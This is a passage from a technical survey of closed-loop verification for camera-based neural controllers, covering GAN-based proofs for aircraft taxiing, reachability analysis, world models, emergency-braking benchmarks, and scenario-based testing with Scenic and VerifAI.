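The team had also trained a network of the small design directly against a discriminator, but rejected it because of mode collapse. This is a common failure in GANs, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image and largely ignores its latent variables. Mode collapse can be dangerous in a proof because it makes verification easier. If the generator produces the same clean picture for every z, the verifier has less variation to cover and computes narrower bounds on the steering, with nothing in its output to show that the generator has collapsed.

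Joining the distilled generator to the image-reading network gives a single ReLU network with four inputs, p, θ, z₁ and z₂. Its outputs are p̂ and θ̂, which the steering law combines into φ.

### From steering bounds to reachable sets

The verifier still has to track the aircraft's state over time. Katz and colleagues covered positions from −11 m to 11 m and headings from −30° to 30° with a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 rectangular cells, each 0.17 m wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, they computed lower and upper bounds on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. They used DeepZ, an incomplete but sound method based on linear relaxation. The grid was practical because it divided only the two state variables, not the 128 pixels.

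The bounds on the steering determine where the aircraft can be one second later. For the cell with p between 3.95 m and 4.13 m and θ between 0° and 0.47°, suppose the steering lies between −3.6° and −2.4°. The new heading is then at least 0° − 3.6° = −3.6°, from the lowest heading and the hardest turn, and at most 0.47° − 2.4° = −1.9°, from the highest heading and the weakest turn. In the same way, the new position lies between 3.80 m and 4.07 m. This rectangle of possible positions and headings touches eight grid cells, and the method marks all eight as reachable.

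Both steps make the set larger than it needs to be. The controller steers harder when the heading is higher, so the highest heading and the weakest turn may never occur together. Rounding up to whole cells enlarges the set further. In this example, the eight cells cover nearly one and a half times the area of the rectangle. The excess grows with each second because the next time step starts from all eight cells. When Cai and colleagues re-ran the method from a single cell, it marked 18 cells as reachable after one time step and 55 after two.

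The grid reduces the problem to a finite graph, with arrows from each cell to the cells the aircraft might occupy next. Katz and colleagues used this graph to answer two questions.

To find out where the aircraft can go from a group of starting cells, they followed the arrows forwards. The cells reached at each step contain the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from the starting states. If two steps in a row reach the same cells, those cells will never change again, so the result holds for all later times.

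A backward search finds the safe starting states. It first marks every cell that extends beyond the edge of the runway, then repeatedly marks every cell with an arrow to a marked cell until there are no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway, however long it taxies and whichever latent variables produce each picture. A marked cell is inconclusive, because loose bounds may be the only reason for the arrows that lead from it off the runway.

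### Safe starts, inconclusive starts and the approach to the centreline

The cells Katz and colleagues proved safe include those around the middle of the runway. Results were inconclusive for cells near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, and in many of them the aircraft does leave the runway. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft 9 m from the centreline and heading 20° outwards gets a steering angle of −15.5°, which is not enough to keep it on the runway. One second later it is 10.08 m from the centreline. No sound verifier could prove that state safe, and improving the vision network would not help unless the steering law or the speed also changed.

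With perfect estimates, an aircraft starting at 8 m with the same heading would turn back at about 9.2 m. Whether the method counts such a start as safe depends on how accurate the network's estimates from the generated images are and how tight the bounds are. The method labels a start "potentially unsafe" if even perfect estimates could not prevent failure, if the network makes a bad mistake, or if only the bounds are too loose. Simulating the joined system from each inconclusive cell would identify many of the real failures, but it could not prove the other cells safe.

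The second result covers every start within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the runway's direction. The reachable set shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing within 16 seconds, or 80 m of travel. Not every aircraft stays on the runway while it converges. One that starts exactly at the edge and points 10° outwards drifts about 0.4 m over it before turning back, even with perfect estimates. The grid extends to 11 m, so the analysis still covers this aircraft, which then converges with the others.

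When Cai and colleagues re-ran the 2021 method, it also converged, but after 22 seconds instead of 16, perhaps because the bounds or the convergence test differed. The final set contained 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. They also tried cells twice as wide and twice as high, with the aircraft starting within 9 m of the centreline. With these cells, the method could no longer prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway beyond the first few seconds. The aircraft and the networks were unchanged, so the failure came only from the coarser grid. Cai and colleagues later developed tighter methods for this system, and other teams have since used it as a test case.

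The 10 m limit is also looser than a manufacturer might want. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required a related network to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, but it failed to do so in some simulated scenarios.

### Recall as a measure of coverage

The proof covers the images the generator can produce. To find out how well these cover the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of the training images that the generator can reproduce to within a chosen distance. The slides for Katz's thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), plot recall against this distance, from 0 to 2.5. Recall rises towards 1 as the distance grows, because more images count as reproduced.

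A recall figure therefore means little without the distance used to compute it. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a deviation of 2.5 must be a total over many pixels. If the deviation is a Euclidean distance, a value of 1 across 128 pixels corresponds to a typical difference of 1/√128 ≈ 0.09 per pixel, or about 23 steps out of 255.

Julian and colleagues found pixel changes that give some idea of how small the distance needs to be. A change of 0.028 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 0.028 × √128 = 0.32, and a series of such changes steered the aircraft off the runway. Akinwande and colleagues measured an error of 0.0407, which corresponds to a length of 0.46. The generated images therefore differ from the simulator's by more than the smallest disturbance known to cause a failure.

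This comparison is too harsh. The error of 0.0407 is for latent variables fixed at zero, and choosing the best values for each picture would reduce it. The disturbances were also the most harmful ones a verifier could find, whereas there is no reason to expect a generator's errors to push the steering in one direction. When Julian and colleagues replaced the verifier with random search, changes of up to 0.035 per pixel never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline. The steering law was different too. Still, the controller may steer differently for two images even when their pixels are close, so comparing the steering angles for each real image and its closest generated one would be more informative.

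An earlier way of computing recall has another weakness, because the result depends on a chosen number, k. Katz, Corso and Strong calculate recall from nearest neighbours in *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, the code for the course project behind the paper. In its usual form, this method generates many images and draws a ball around each, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it lies inside any ball. The repository's example uses k = 30. A larger k makes the balls larger and raises recall without any change to the generator.

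That example also passes only the images to the recall function, without their positions and headings. A real picture taken 4 m from the centreline could then count as covered because it resembles a generated picture for 3 m. The proof, however, requires the generator to produce the right image for each state. If it produces the 4 m view only when its input is 3 m, the verifier checks the controller's response to that view at 3 m but not at 4 m.

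Like Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property, even a careful version of recall measures coverage but not validity. It is also an average over the generator's training images. If 98% of them count as reproduced, the other 2% could all show the gap between two dashes, where Julian and colleagues found the network easiest to mislead.

### One stretch of runway and two unnamed latent variables

All 10,000 training images for the generator came from random positions along a 200 m stretch of runway, which the repository describes as "clean". The image-reading network was trained on 51,463 images from the whole runway. The proof therefore checks a controller that works on varied pavement using only images like those from the clean stretch. Julian and colleagues list skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots among the things a real taxiway contains, and the generator had little or no chance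 to learn them. The proof holds for any length of time, but only while the view ahead resembles that stretch, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds at 5 m/s.

Within that stretch, the images still vary with the aircraft's position along the runway, mainly because the painted dashes enter and leave the view. Katz and colleagues recorded this downtrack position for every training image but did not give it to the generator, so the latent variables had to represent it. Using it as a third input would have made the proof's claim clearer, for example "for every position between 0 and 200 m". It would also have required another dimension in the grid, or a wider range of images for each cell.

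Leaving it out makes the proof conservative in one respect. A real aircraft advances 5 m between pictures, so it passes dashes and gaps in a fixed order. The verifier lets z₁ and z₂ change freely every second, so the aircraft can meet the worst picture each time. A proof under this assumption is stronger than necessary, provided the generator can produce every real picture.

Akinwande and colleagues object to the whole approach because a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions, so an operator can't tell from the proof when it applies. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the limits on a meaningless latent variable have to be wide, so the verifier must handle many images the camera would never take. Both objections can be right about the same generator, since its set of images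 may include impossible ones and still lack some real ones.

### Cutting the latent range from 1 to 0.8

In the first verification run, z₁ and z₂ covered the full range from −1 to 1. Using the results, the team found generated images with visible artefacts, so they narrowed the range of both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 and verified the system again. GAN users often restrict latent variables this way because images from the middle of the range tend to look better, though they are less varied.

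The cut is reasonable because a controller shouldn't fail verification over a picture that only a faulty generator could produce, and removing such pictures improves the validity of the set. But each latent variable lost a fifth of its range, so the remaining square has 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original area. Because training spread the latent values evenly, the removed part produced 36% of the images that the generator learned to make. Some of them had artefacts, but others may have been good copies of real pictures, including unusual ones. Shrinking the range can lower recall but can't raise it, so a figure measured on the full range would no longer apply.

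It would also be safer to choose the range before running the verifier, based on image quality and recall, using images from all over the latent square. Someone who looks at the images behind a failed proof will tend to find faults in them, and will be less inclined to examine the images behind a successful one. If the range had to change later, reporting the results for both ranges would show how much of the safe region depends on the cut.

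According to Ladner and colleagues, one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition still uses the joined taxiing network with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The competition report attributes this range to "environmental changes".

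## Later closed-loop proofs with learned and geometric camera models

The 2021 taxiing proof used images of only 8 × 16 pixels and a generator small enough for a verifier to handle. Even so, error built up from step to step and made the reachable sets too large. Later work reduced this error, used larger images and trained better generators. Other teams modelled the camera geometrically, or left images out and modelled only the errors in the network's estimates.

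### Joining several steps into one network

Cai and colleagues name the two sources of looseness in the earlier method. One-step error comes from bounding the heading and the steering separately, and multi-step error comes from rounding up to whole cells.

Joining the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one function that maps a state to the next state can reduce one-step error. Suppose the heading θ is between 0° and 1°, the steering angle is exactly −0.44θ, and the new heading is the sum of the two. Bounding the heading and steering angle separately puts the new heading between −0.44° and 1°. Keeping the relationship between them gives 0.56θ, which lies between 0° and 0.56°.

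Adding the equations of motion as a last layer and running α,β-CROWN failed for taxiing. The equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the verifier's first rough bounds on that angle went past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. The team therefore used nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks. It describes the possible outputs as a collection of star sets, each of the form

{c + Vα : Aα ≤ b}

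Here c is a point, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities limit the coefficients α. The same α describes the inputs, so each set records which steering angles go with which states. The method approximates the sine and tangent with straight lines and adds an interval that covers the largest possible error.

To reduce multi-step error, Cai and colleagues unroll the loop by chaining several copies of the joined function, and they round up to grid cells only at the end. Each copy has its own latent variables because the surroundings may change between pictures.

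| Method (taxiing) | Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Joined, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Joined, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The two-step method also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway when using the coarser grid, where the other two methods failed. But the second step made the computation take 77 times as long, even with these tiny images.

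### Emergency braking, and what the camera can decide

In Cai and colleagues' second test, a car approaches a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. The state is the distance d, up to 60 m, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, a network called the perception head estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image. A second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The car must stop before d reaches 0.

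Akinwande and colleagues read the braking constants from the released model. With a time step Δt of 0.05 seconds, the car moves according to

new d = d − v·Δt
new v = v − (2.53 + 5.40u)·Δt

Full braking therefore slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car moving at speed v needs about v²/(2 × 7.93) to stop. That is 25 m at 20 m/s and 57 m at 30 m/s. A car that starts 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s will hit it whatever the network estimates. The benchmark divides the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and about 3,310 of them contain at least one starting state from which the car crashes even under full braking.

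With these constants, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even when u = 0, so it stops from 10 m/s within about 20 m. About 3,770 cells are therefore safe whatever braking command the controller gives. Its choices can affect safety only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

The generator that replaces the camera takes the distance and four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01. The published architecture draws each latent variable from a standard normal distribution, so these limits include only about 0.8% of the values drawn for one variable and about four billionths of the combinations of all four. The proof therefore covers almost no variation between pictures taken at the same distance.

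Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 random starts in each cell and then tried to prove the cells in which they had found no collision. They repeated the analysis with slower controllers:

| Pictures per second | Collision found | Proved, one step | Proved, two steps | Proved, three steps | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
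| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 20 pictures a second, the one-step method proved nothing, not even for a car 60 m away and almost stopped. Without braking, that car loses 0.13 m/s in one step, which is less than the height of a cell, so rounding can restore the lost speed. Rounding also adds the next cell closer to the obstacle. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the real car stopped long before. The three-step method proved 2,669 cells, fewer than the 3,770 that can be proved from the car's lowest deceleration alone.

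A slower controller has slightly more collisions but is much easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. The proof at 5 Hz is therefore far more complete.

The team also tested a colour version whose generator and perception head use attention layers, which relate every part of an image to every other. At 10 pictures a second, they used three steps to prove 5,707 cells and left 776 undecided, after 3,609 hours of computing.

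### A world model with the sun as its latent variable

A world model is a network that predicts what a system would observe in its environment. Akinwande and colleagues use one as a renderer and give its latent variables physical meanings. The colour braking model has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°. The proof covers every altitude in that range, a much clearer condition than ±0.01 in four unnamed variables.

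The renderer builds an image in four stages:

1. A linear layer turns the state into 32 small grids of 4 × 4 numbers, called feature maps.
2. Three upsampling layers each double the width and height, ending with eight feature maps of 32 × 32.
3. The sun's altitude z rescales and shifts each feature map.
4. A last layer combines the maps into a colour image, z adjusts each colour again, and a tanh function limits the pixel values.

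The adjustment in stages 3 and 4 is

new h = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where h is a feature map and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The product γ(z)·h is the only operation that standard verifiers don't already handle as part of an ordinary layer. To bound it, the team uses the McCormick relaxation. If x is at least x₀ and y is at least y₀, then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) can't be negative, and so

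xy ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. Three similar inequalities, using the other limits, complete the bounds.

In this design, the state determines the shape of the scene, and the sun changes only its appearance. For a given state, the eight feature maps are fixed and z changes only how strongly each one contributes, so a shadow that lengthens as the sun sinks can appear only as a fade between fixed patterns. The verifier lets z change freely at every step, so the proof covers even drives in which the sun moves from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second.

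Training needs no discriminator. The team recorded 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives, each with a fixed sun altitude, and trained the renderer to reproduce them from the state and z. Training took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. They compared this renderer and similar ones with the earlier GANs on frames from drives left out of training. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how closely the local patterns in two images match, and equals 1 for identical images.

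| Images | Generator | Parameters | Error per pixel (0 to 1) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
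| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The colour comparison gives the world model an advantage because it received the true sun altitude for each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at zero. The braking GANs were also trained on unpublished images, which may show different roads or weather. The taxiing comparison is fairer, and the world model's pixel error is still about a fifth lower. For the road, even the lower error of 0.1181 equals about 30 of 255 brightness steps.

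### Settling all 10,000 cells

Akinwande and colleagues follow each cell separately until the car stops, and try the cheapest methods first.

Falsification simulates 5,000 random starts and latent values per cell and rechecks any collision with higher-precision arithmetic. One confirmed collision marks the whole cell as unsafe.

Forward analysis computes bounds on the distance and speed at each step. The cell passes if the upper bound on speed reaches zero before the lower bound on distance does. If this check fails, the program adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds and splits the cell into up to 6 × 6 smaller ones (12 × 12 in three cases). It then applies symbolic analysis to the cells it still hasn't verified, unrolling several steps much as Cai and colleagues do.

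Backward analysis starts from the collision and encloses all states that could lead to it in the remaining time. If the forward bounds at some step don't overlap this set, the cell is safe. For example, a car at 2 m/s stops within 0.9 m even without braking. If the forward bounds show that the car is at least 5 m away and moving at no more than 2 m/s, the analysis can stop there, no matter how loose later bounds would have become.

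| Method that settled the cell | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Adjusted slopes and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The greyscale column uses Cai and colleagues' own GAN at 20 images a second, so the procedure resolved the 38% of the benchmark that they had left undecided. About 3,310 of the 3,464 unsafe cells contain a starting state from which no controller could avoid a collision. In the other 150 or so, better estimates or earlier braking might have prevented the collision. Of the 6,536 safe cells, roughly 2,770 are safe only because the controller brakes when it should.

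For the colour version, the procedure settled 82% of the cells. Of the 1,825 undecided cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. At least 900 of the proved cells depend on the controller's braking. The team estimates that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

They also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception head with a convolutional one, which combines only neighbouring pixels at each layer and is easier to bound. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours per head, they proved 120 cells with the convolutional head and only 10 with an attention head of the original size. But the attention head was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional one.

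The bounds use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that they are sound against rounding errors.

### One picture per state

Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables altogether. Their deterministic world model turns each state into a single greyscale image of 96 × 96 pixels. To find out which pixels matter, they cover small patches of a real image and measure how much the controller's action changes. Training gives these pixels more weight and adds a penalty

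λ·‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²

where C is the controller, I the real image and Î the generated one.

They compared this deterministic model with a GAN on a braking car and three standard control tasks. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the bounds on the safety margin were 0.014 wide with the deterministic model and 0.963 wide with the GAN. The deterministic model's images also led to more accurate actions in all four tasks. The penalty helped most in a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, cutting the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

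The bounds are narrow partly because the claim is weaker. The model assumes that the camera takes the same picture every time the system is in a given state, so the proof does not cover changes in light, weather or background. The penalty can also hide bad images. With λ = 100, the actions stayed accurate even though the image error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without the penalty. Geng and colleagues note that such a model fits the controller instead of the camera, and use λ = 0.1. Akinwande and colleagues avoid the problem by training on images alone.

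A variational autoencoder can describe typical images without linking them to exact positions. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) trains one on views from a simulated car and groups the encoded images by steering action. For each group, it draws a convex region around sampled points in the latent space, then uses α,β-CROWN to check that the controller's action stays in the intended range for every image decoded from that region. For some regions, it adds images with changed brightness or added motion blur and assumes that the correct action stays the same.

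The method assumes that encoding and decoding an image barely changes the controller's output, with a target of about 1%. The researchers can measure this on their images but don't prove it for others. The formal definition also groups images by the controller's own output, so if the controller steers left at a right-hand bend, that image goes in the "left" group and steering left is treated as correct. The method doesn't model the car's motion, so it can't show that the car stays on the road.

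### Writing the camera as equations

A runway is simple enough to draw without a learned generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models a landing camera whose 16 × 16 pixel black-and-white images show only the two long edges of the runway, as white lines. The model is a pinhole camera, in which a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a horizontal position proportional to X/Z.

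A ReLU network can't reproduce this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid it by using the positions of the runway lines' ends in the image to describe the aircraft's state. A pixel is white if a runway line crosses one of its four edges. To test for a crossing, the network checks whether the ends of the line lie on opposite sides of the edge, and whether the ends of the edge lie on opposite sides of the line. Each check compares the signs of two numbers a and b, which agree exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, so the whole camera becomes a network with hand-set weights, using 68 neurons per pixel for each line.

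They divided the states into 4,096 regions and computed how much the control action could vary within a region without making the landing unsafe. A verifier then checked the combined camera and controller against that limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per region. They report that the controller avoids a specified unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch. The search covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 50 m of flight, and the published run times cover at most 600 of the regions.

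This camera model needs no training data, and its images match the pinhole equations exactly. But the proof assumes a runway with no texture, shadows or other markings, and a camera with no noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry name the missing noise as a limitation. Estornell and colleagues also compute reachable sets for a controller. Their method moves marked objects within an image and allows for uncertainty in how those objects appear.

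### Modelling the errors instead of the images

The equations of motion depend on a picture only through the estimate that the network derives from it. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, therefore replace the camera and the network with a set of possible estimates. If the true distance from the lane's centre and the true heading form the pair z\*, the estimate z may be anything that satisfies

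‖z − (Az\* + b)‖ ≤ r

The method finds A and b by fitting a line to the network's estimates on sample images, which captures any steady bias. It then sets r just below the smallest error that could take the car out of its safe set. A program checker can verify the controller's actual code with the set of estimates within r of the fitted line in place of the camera.

The proof assumes that every image leads to an estimate inside the set. It needs no assumption about individual pixels, so it works with large vision networks such as LaneNet, which finds lane markings in 512 × 256 pixel images. Hsieh and colleagues test this assumption by sampling simulated roads with different lighting and lane layouts. In some conditions over 90% of the estimates fell inside the set, and in others far fewer did. They warn that this share isn't the probability that the car is safe, because the sampled conditions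 may not match real ones. An estimate outside the set doesn't necessarily cause an accident either, but the proof no longer applies.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use probabilities instead of a fixed limit. They ran a Boeing taxiing network on 11,108 images and tabulated its estimates in a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true state leads to each estimate. Of 7,035 images with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly. It mistook 30.4% for a left turn and 2.1% for a right turn. Combining these probabilities with a simple model of the aircraft and its controller gives a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. A program can then compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

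The analysis of 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. Confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images, took much longer to compute, and the team couldn't analyze more than four steps in two hours. They also tested a filter that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that their distribution never changes. Their Markov chain also treats errors on successive images as independent, given the aircraft's state. But a puddle or a low sun that misleads the network once will probably mislead it again a second later, and repeated errors in one direction are the most dangerous kind. The model can also miss rare mistakes. The network never answered "right" on the 2,101 images with the aircraft turned left,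 so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero, but that many images can't rule out a rate of about one in 700.

The assumption of a fixed distribution fails when the light changes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for a network used in aircraft taxiing in bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and mistook 44 for a turn to one particular side. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and made that mistake on 621, so probabilities measured in bright conditions would badly underestimate the risk in the dark. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step that checks the guarantee against data from the setting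 where the system will operate.

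## Scenario description languages as specifications of what a system may see

An engineer testing a camera system usually thinks in terms of scenes, such as a car parked badly in the rain at dusk. Scenario description languages let the engineer define the set of inputs in those terms. A short program specifies which objects may appear, where they may be, and the possible times of day and weather conditions. A simulator then renders each scene the program allows.

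*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language of this kind, also called Scenic, for still scenes. A longer paper with the same short title (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) extended the language to moving traffic.

### A scenario program, line by line

The program below describes two cars near the kerb. A first line, omitted here, loads the simulator's map and its types of car.

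```
1  param time = Range(16, 20)
2  param weather = Uniform('clear', 'rain')
3  ego = Car on road
4  spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
5  parked = Car left of spot by Range(0.2, 0.6)
6  other = Car ahead of parked by Range(2, 8)
7  require (distance to other) < 40
8  require[0.8] (distance to parked) > 10
```

Line 1 draws a time uniformly between 16:00 and 20:00, and line 2 picks clear weather or rain with equal probability. Line 3 places the ego car, which carries the camera, at a random point on the road, facing along it. Line 4 picks a random point on the kerb within the camera's view.

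Line 5 places a car to the left of that point, with a gap of 0.2 to 0.6 m between its side and the kerb. The position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the model that Scenic picks first. Line 6 puts another car 2 to 8 m in front of the parked one.

Line 7 is a hard constraint. If the other car is 40 m or more from the ego car, Scenic discards the scene and draws a new one. Line 8 is a soft constraint, which Scenic enforces on a random 80% of scenes, so at least 80% of them satisfy it. By default, Scenic also rejects scenes in which objects overlap, leave the permitted area or lie outside the camera's view.

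For moving traffic, the program also gives each car or pedestrian a behaviour, such as following a lane and braking when within 5 m of an obstacle. The simulator computes the resulting motion.

### The set behind the program

A Scenic program P defines a probability distribution over scenes. A scene s is a list of values, such as each car's position, heading, model and colour, plus the time and weather. The support of the program, supp(P), is the set of all scenes it can generate. If R is the renderer, the part of the simulator that turns a scene into an image, the program defines the perturbation set

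S = {R(s) : s in supp(P)}

and the specification is that f(R(s)) has the required property for every s in supp(P). This has the same form as the sets of transformed photographs, with the renderer in place of the transformation and the support in place of the parameter box. It doesn't need an original photograph, and the scene supplies the correct answer, since the simulator knows where every car is.

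The example has six continuous parameters: the time, two coordinates for the ego car, one position along the kerb and two gaps. The weather also varies, and so do the cars' models and colours, which the program leaves to defaults in the simulator's library. In the library that Fremont, Kim and colleagues wrote for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a car is one of 13 models, and its colour follows real-world statistics.

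A proof over the support ignores how likely each scene is. Line 8 makes scenes with the parked car within 10 m less common but leaves them in the support, so a proof would have to cover them. If an engineer gives a gap the normal distribution Normal(2, 0.1), almost every sample lies between 1.7 and 2.3 m, but a proof would have to cover gaps of any size that the other constraints allow. A program meant for proof should therefore use bounded ranges.

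Fremont, Yue and colleagues intended a weaker guarantee. They describe the program as a distribution of environments in which the system is "expected to operate correctly with high probability". Random testing can support such a claim if real scenes occur with the probabilities given in the program.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

To prove the stronger claim, a verifier would have to bound every pixel over the whole support. The sound bounds on a renderer that draws scenes as soft coloured blobs were already several times too wide for small camera movements. A game engine also computes shadows, reflections and rain, and a tiny movement can switch a pixel from one object to another. Grand Theft Auto V is closed-source, so a verifier has no access to its rendering code.

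Scenario programs are therefore nearly always used for testing. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses the term "semi-formal verification" for methods that check a formal specification by best-effort search.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, present a toolkit for this search. It treats the simulator as a black box and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scene that the program allows.
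2. Run the simulator with the complete system, including its camera network and controller.
3. Compute a score ρ that measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement.
4. Record any failure in a table, and use the score to choose the next scene.

If the requirement is to stay more than 5 m from another car, ρ is the smallest distance during the run minus 5. A closest approach of 5.3 m gives 0.3 and one of 3 m gives −2, so the search can move towards failures before it finds one. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampling gradually shifts the distribution towards parameters that give low scores. VerifAI also offers methods that ignore the scores, including random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over the parameter space. When the search uses the scores, the share of runs that fail no longer estimates how often the system fails under the original program.

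In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions, speed, reaction time and colour of the broken-down vehicle. When that vehicle was orange, the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

### Shadows, dim light and a runway intersection

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applies VerifAI to a Boeing research prototype in the flight simulator X-Plane. The program varied the aircraft's distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), sideways position (up to 8 m from the centreline) and heading (up to 30° off), as well as the clouds, the rain and the time of day (6 am to 6 pm). The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

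The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, every failed case they had found passed, so the network, not the steering, was at fault.

Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed three main causes. The aircraft consistently missed the centreline in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off around 1,450 m, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. The third cause was harder to find, because the network did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the test with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

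They then retrained the network on simulated images, keeping the training set the same size:

| Training images | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The first two retrained networks performed consistently at all times of day, but the one trained on evenly spread scenes still failed at the intersection. The last network seldom left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline and did worse than the other two elsewhere. Training the second network in the table further with 20% more images, all from the intersection, lowered its success rate from 82% to 73%.

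The researchers say a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The retraining also used the same simulator and runway as the tests, so the gains may not carry over to another airport. But the search found failures that the GAN-based taxiing proof was unlikely to reveal, because its generator was trained on 200 m of clean runway.

### Diagnosing a car detector

Fremont, Kim and colleagues used Scenic to test SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. They trained it on 4,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, each showing one to four cars roughly aligned with the road. They then changed the Scenic program to fix the time and weather. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars it finds.

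| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any time and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

In the dark and rain, the network still found most of the cars, but more of its boxes were wrong. The test changed time and weather together, so it can't separate their effects. Testing the network at midnight in clear weather and at noon in rain would separate them.

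A second experiment used 5,000 images captured while the game's software drove. Precision was 72.9% on ordinary scenes from this collection but 62.8% on scenes in which one car partly hides another. Replacing 250 training images with scenes of overlapping cars raised precision on such scenes to 68.9%, while precision on ordinary scenes barely changed, at 73.1%. These figures are averages over eight training runs.

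Scenic also helped to explain why the first network drew three boxes around one car in an image, a precision of 33.3%. The team wrote variants of the scene, changing some features and keeping the rest. Precision rose to 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied, but only to 50.5% when the background did. Further variants showed that the network also had trouble with cars close to the camera, seen at certain angles. Replacing 10% of the training images with scenes of close cars raised precision on the general test from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

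### From the simulator to a test track

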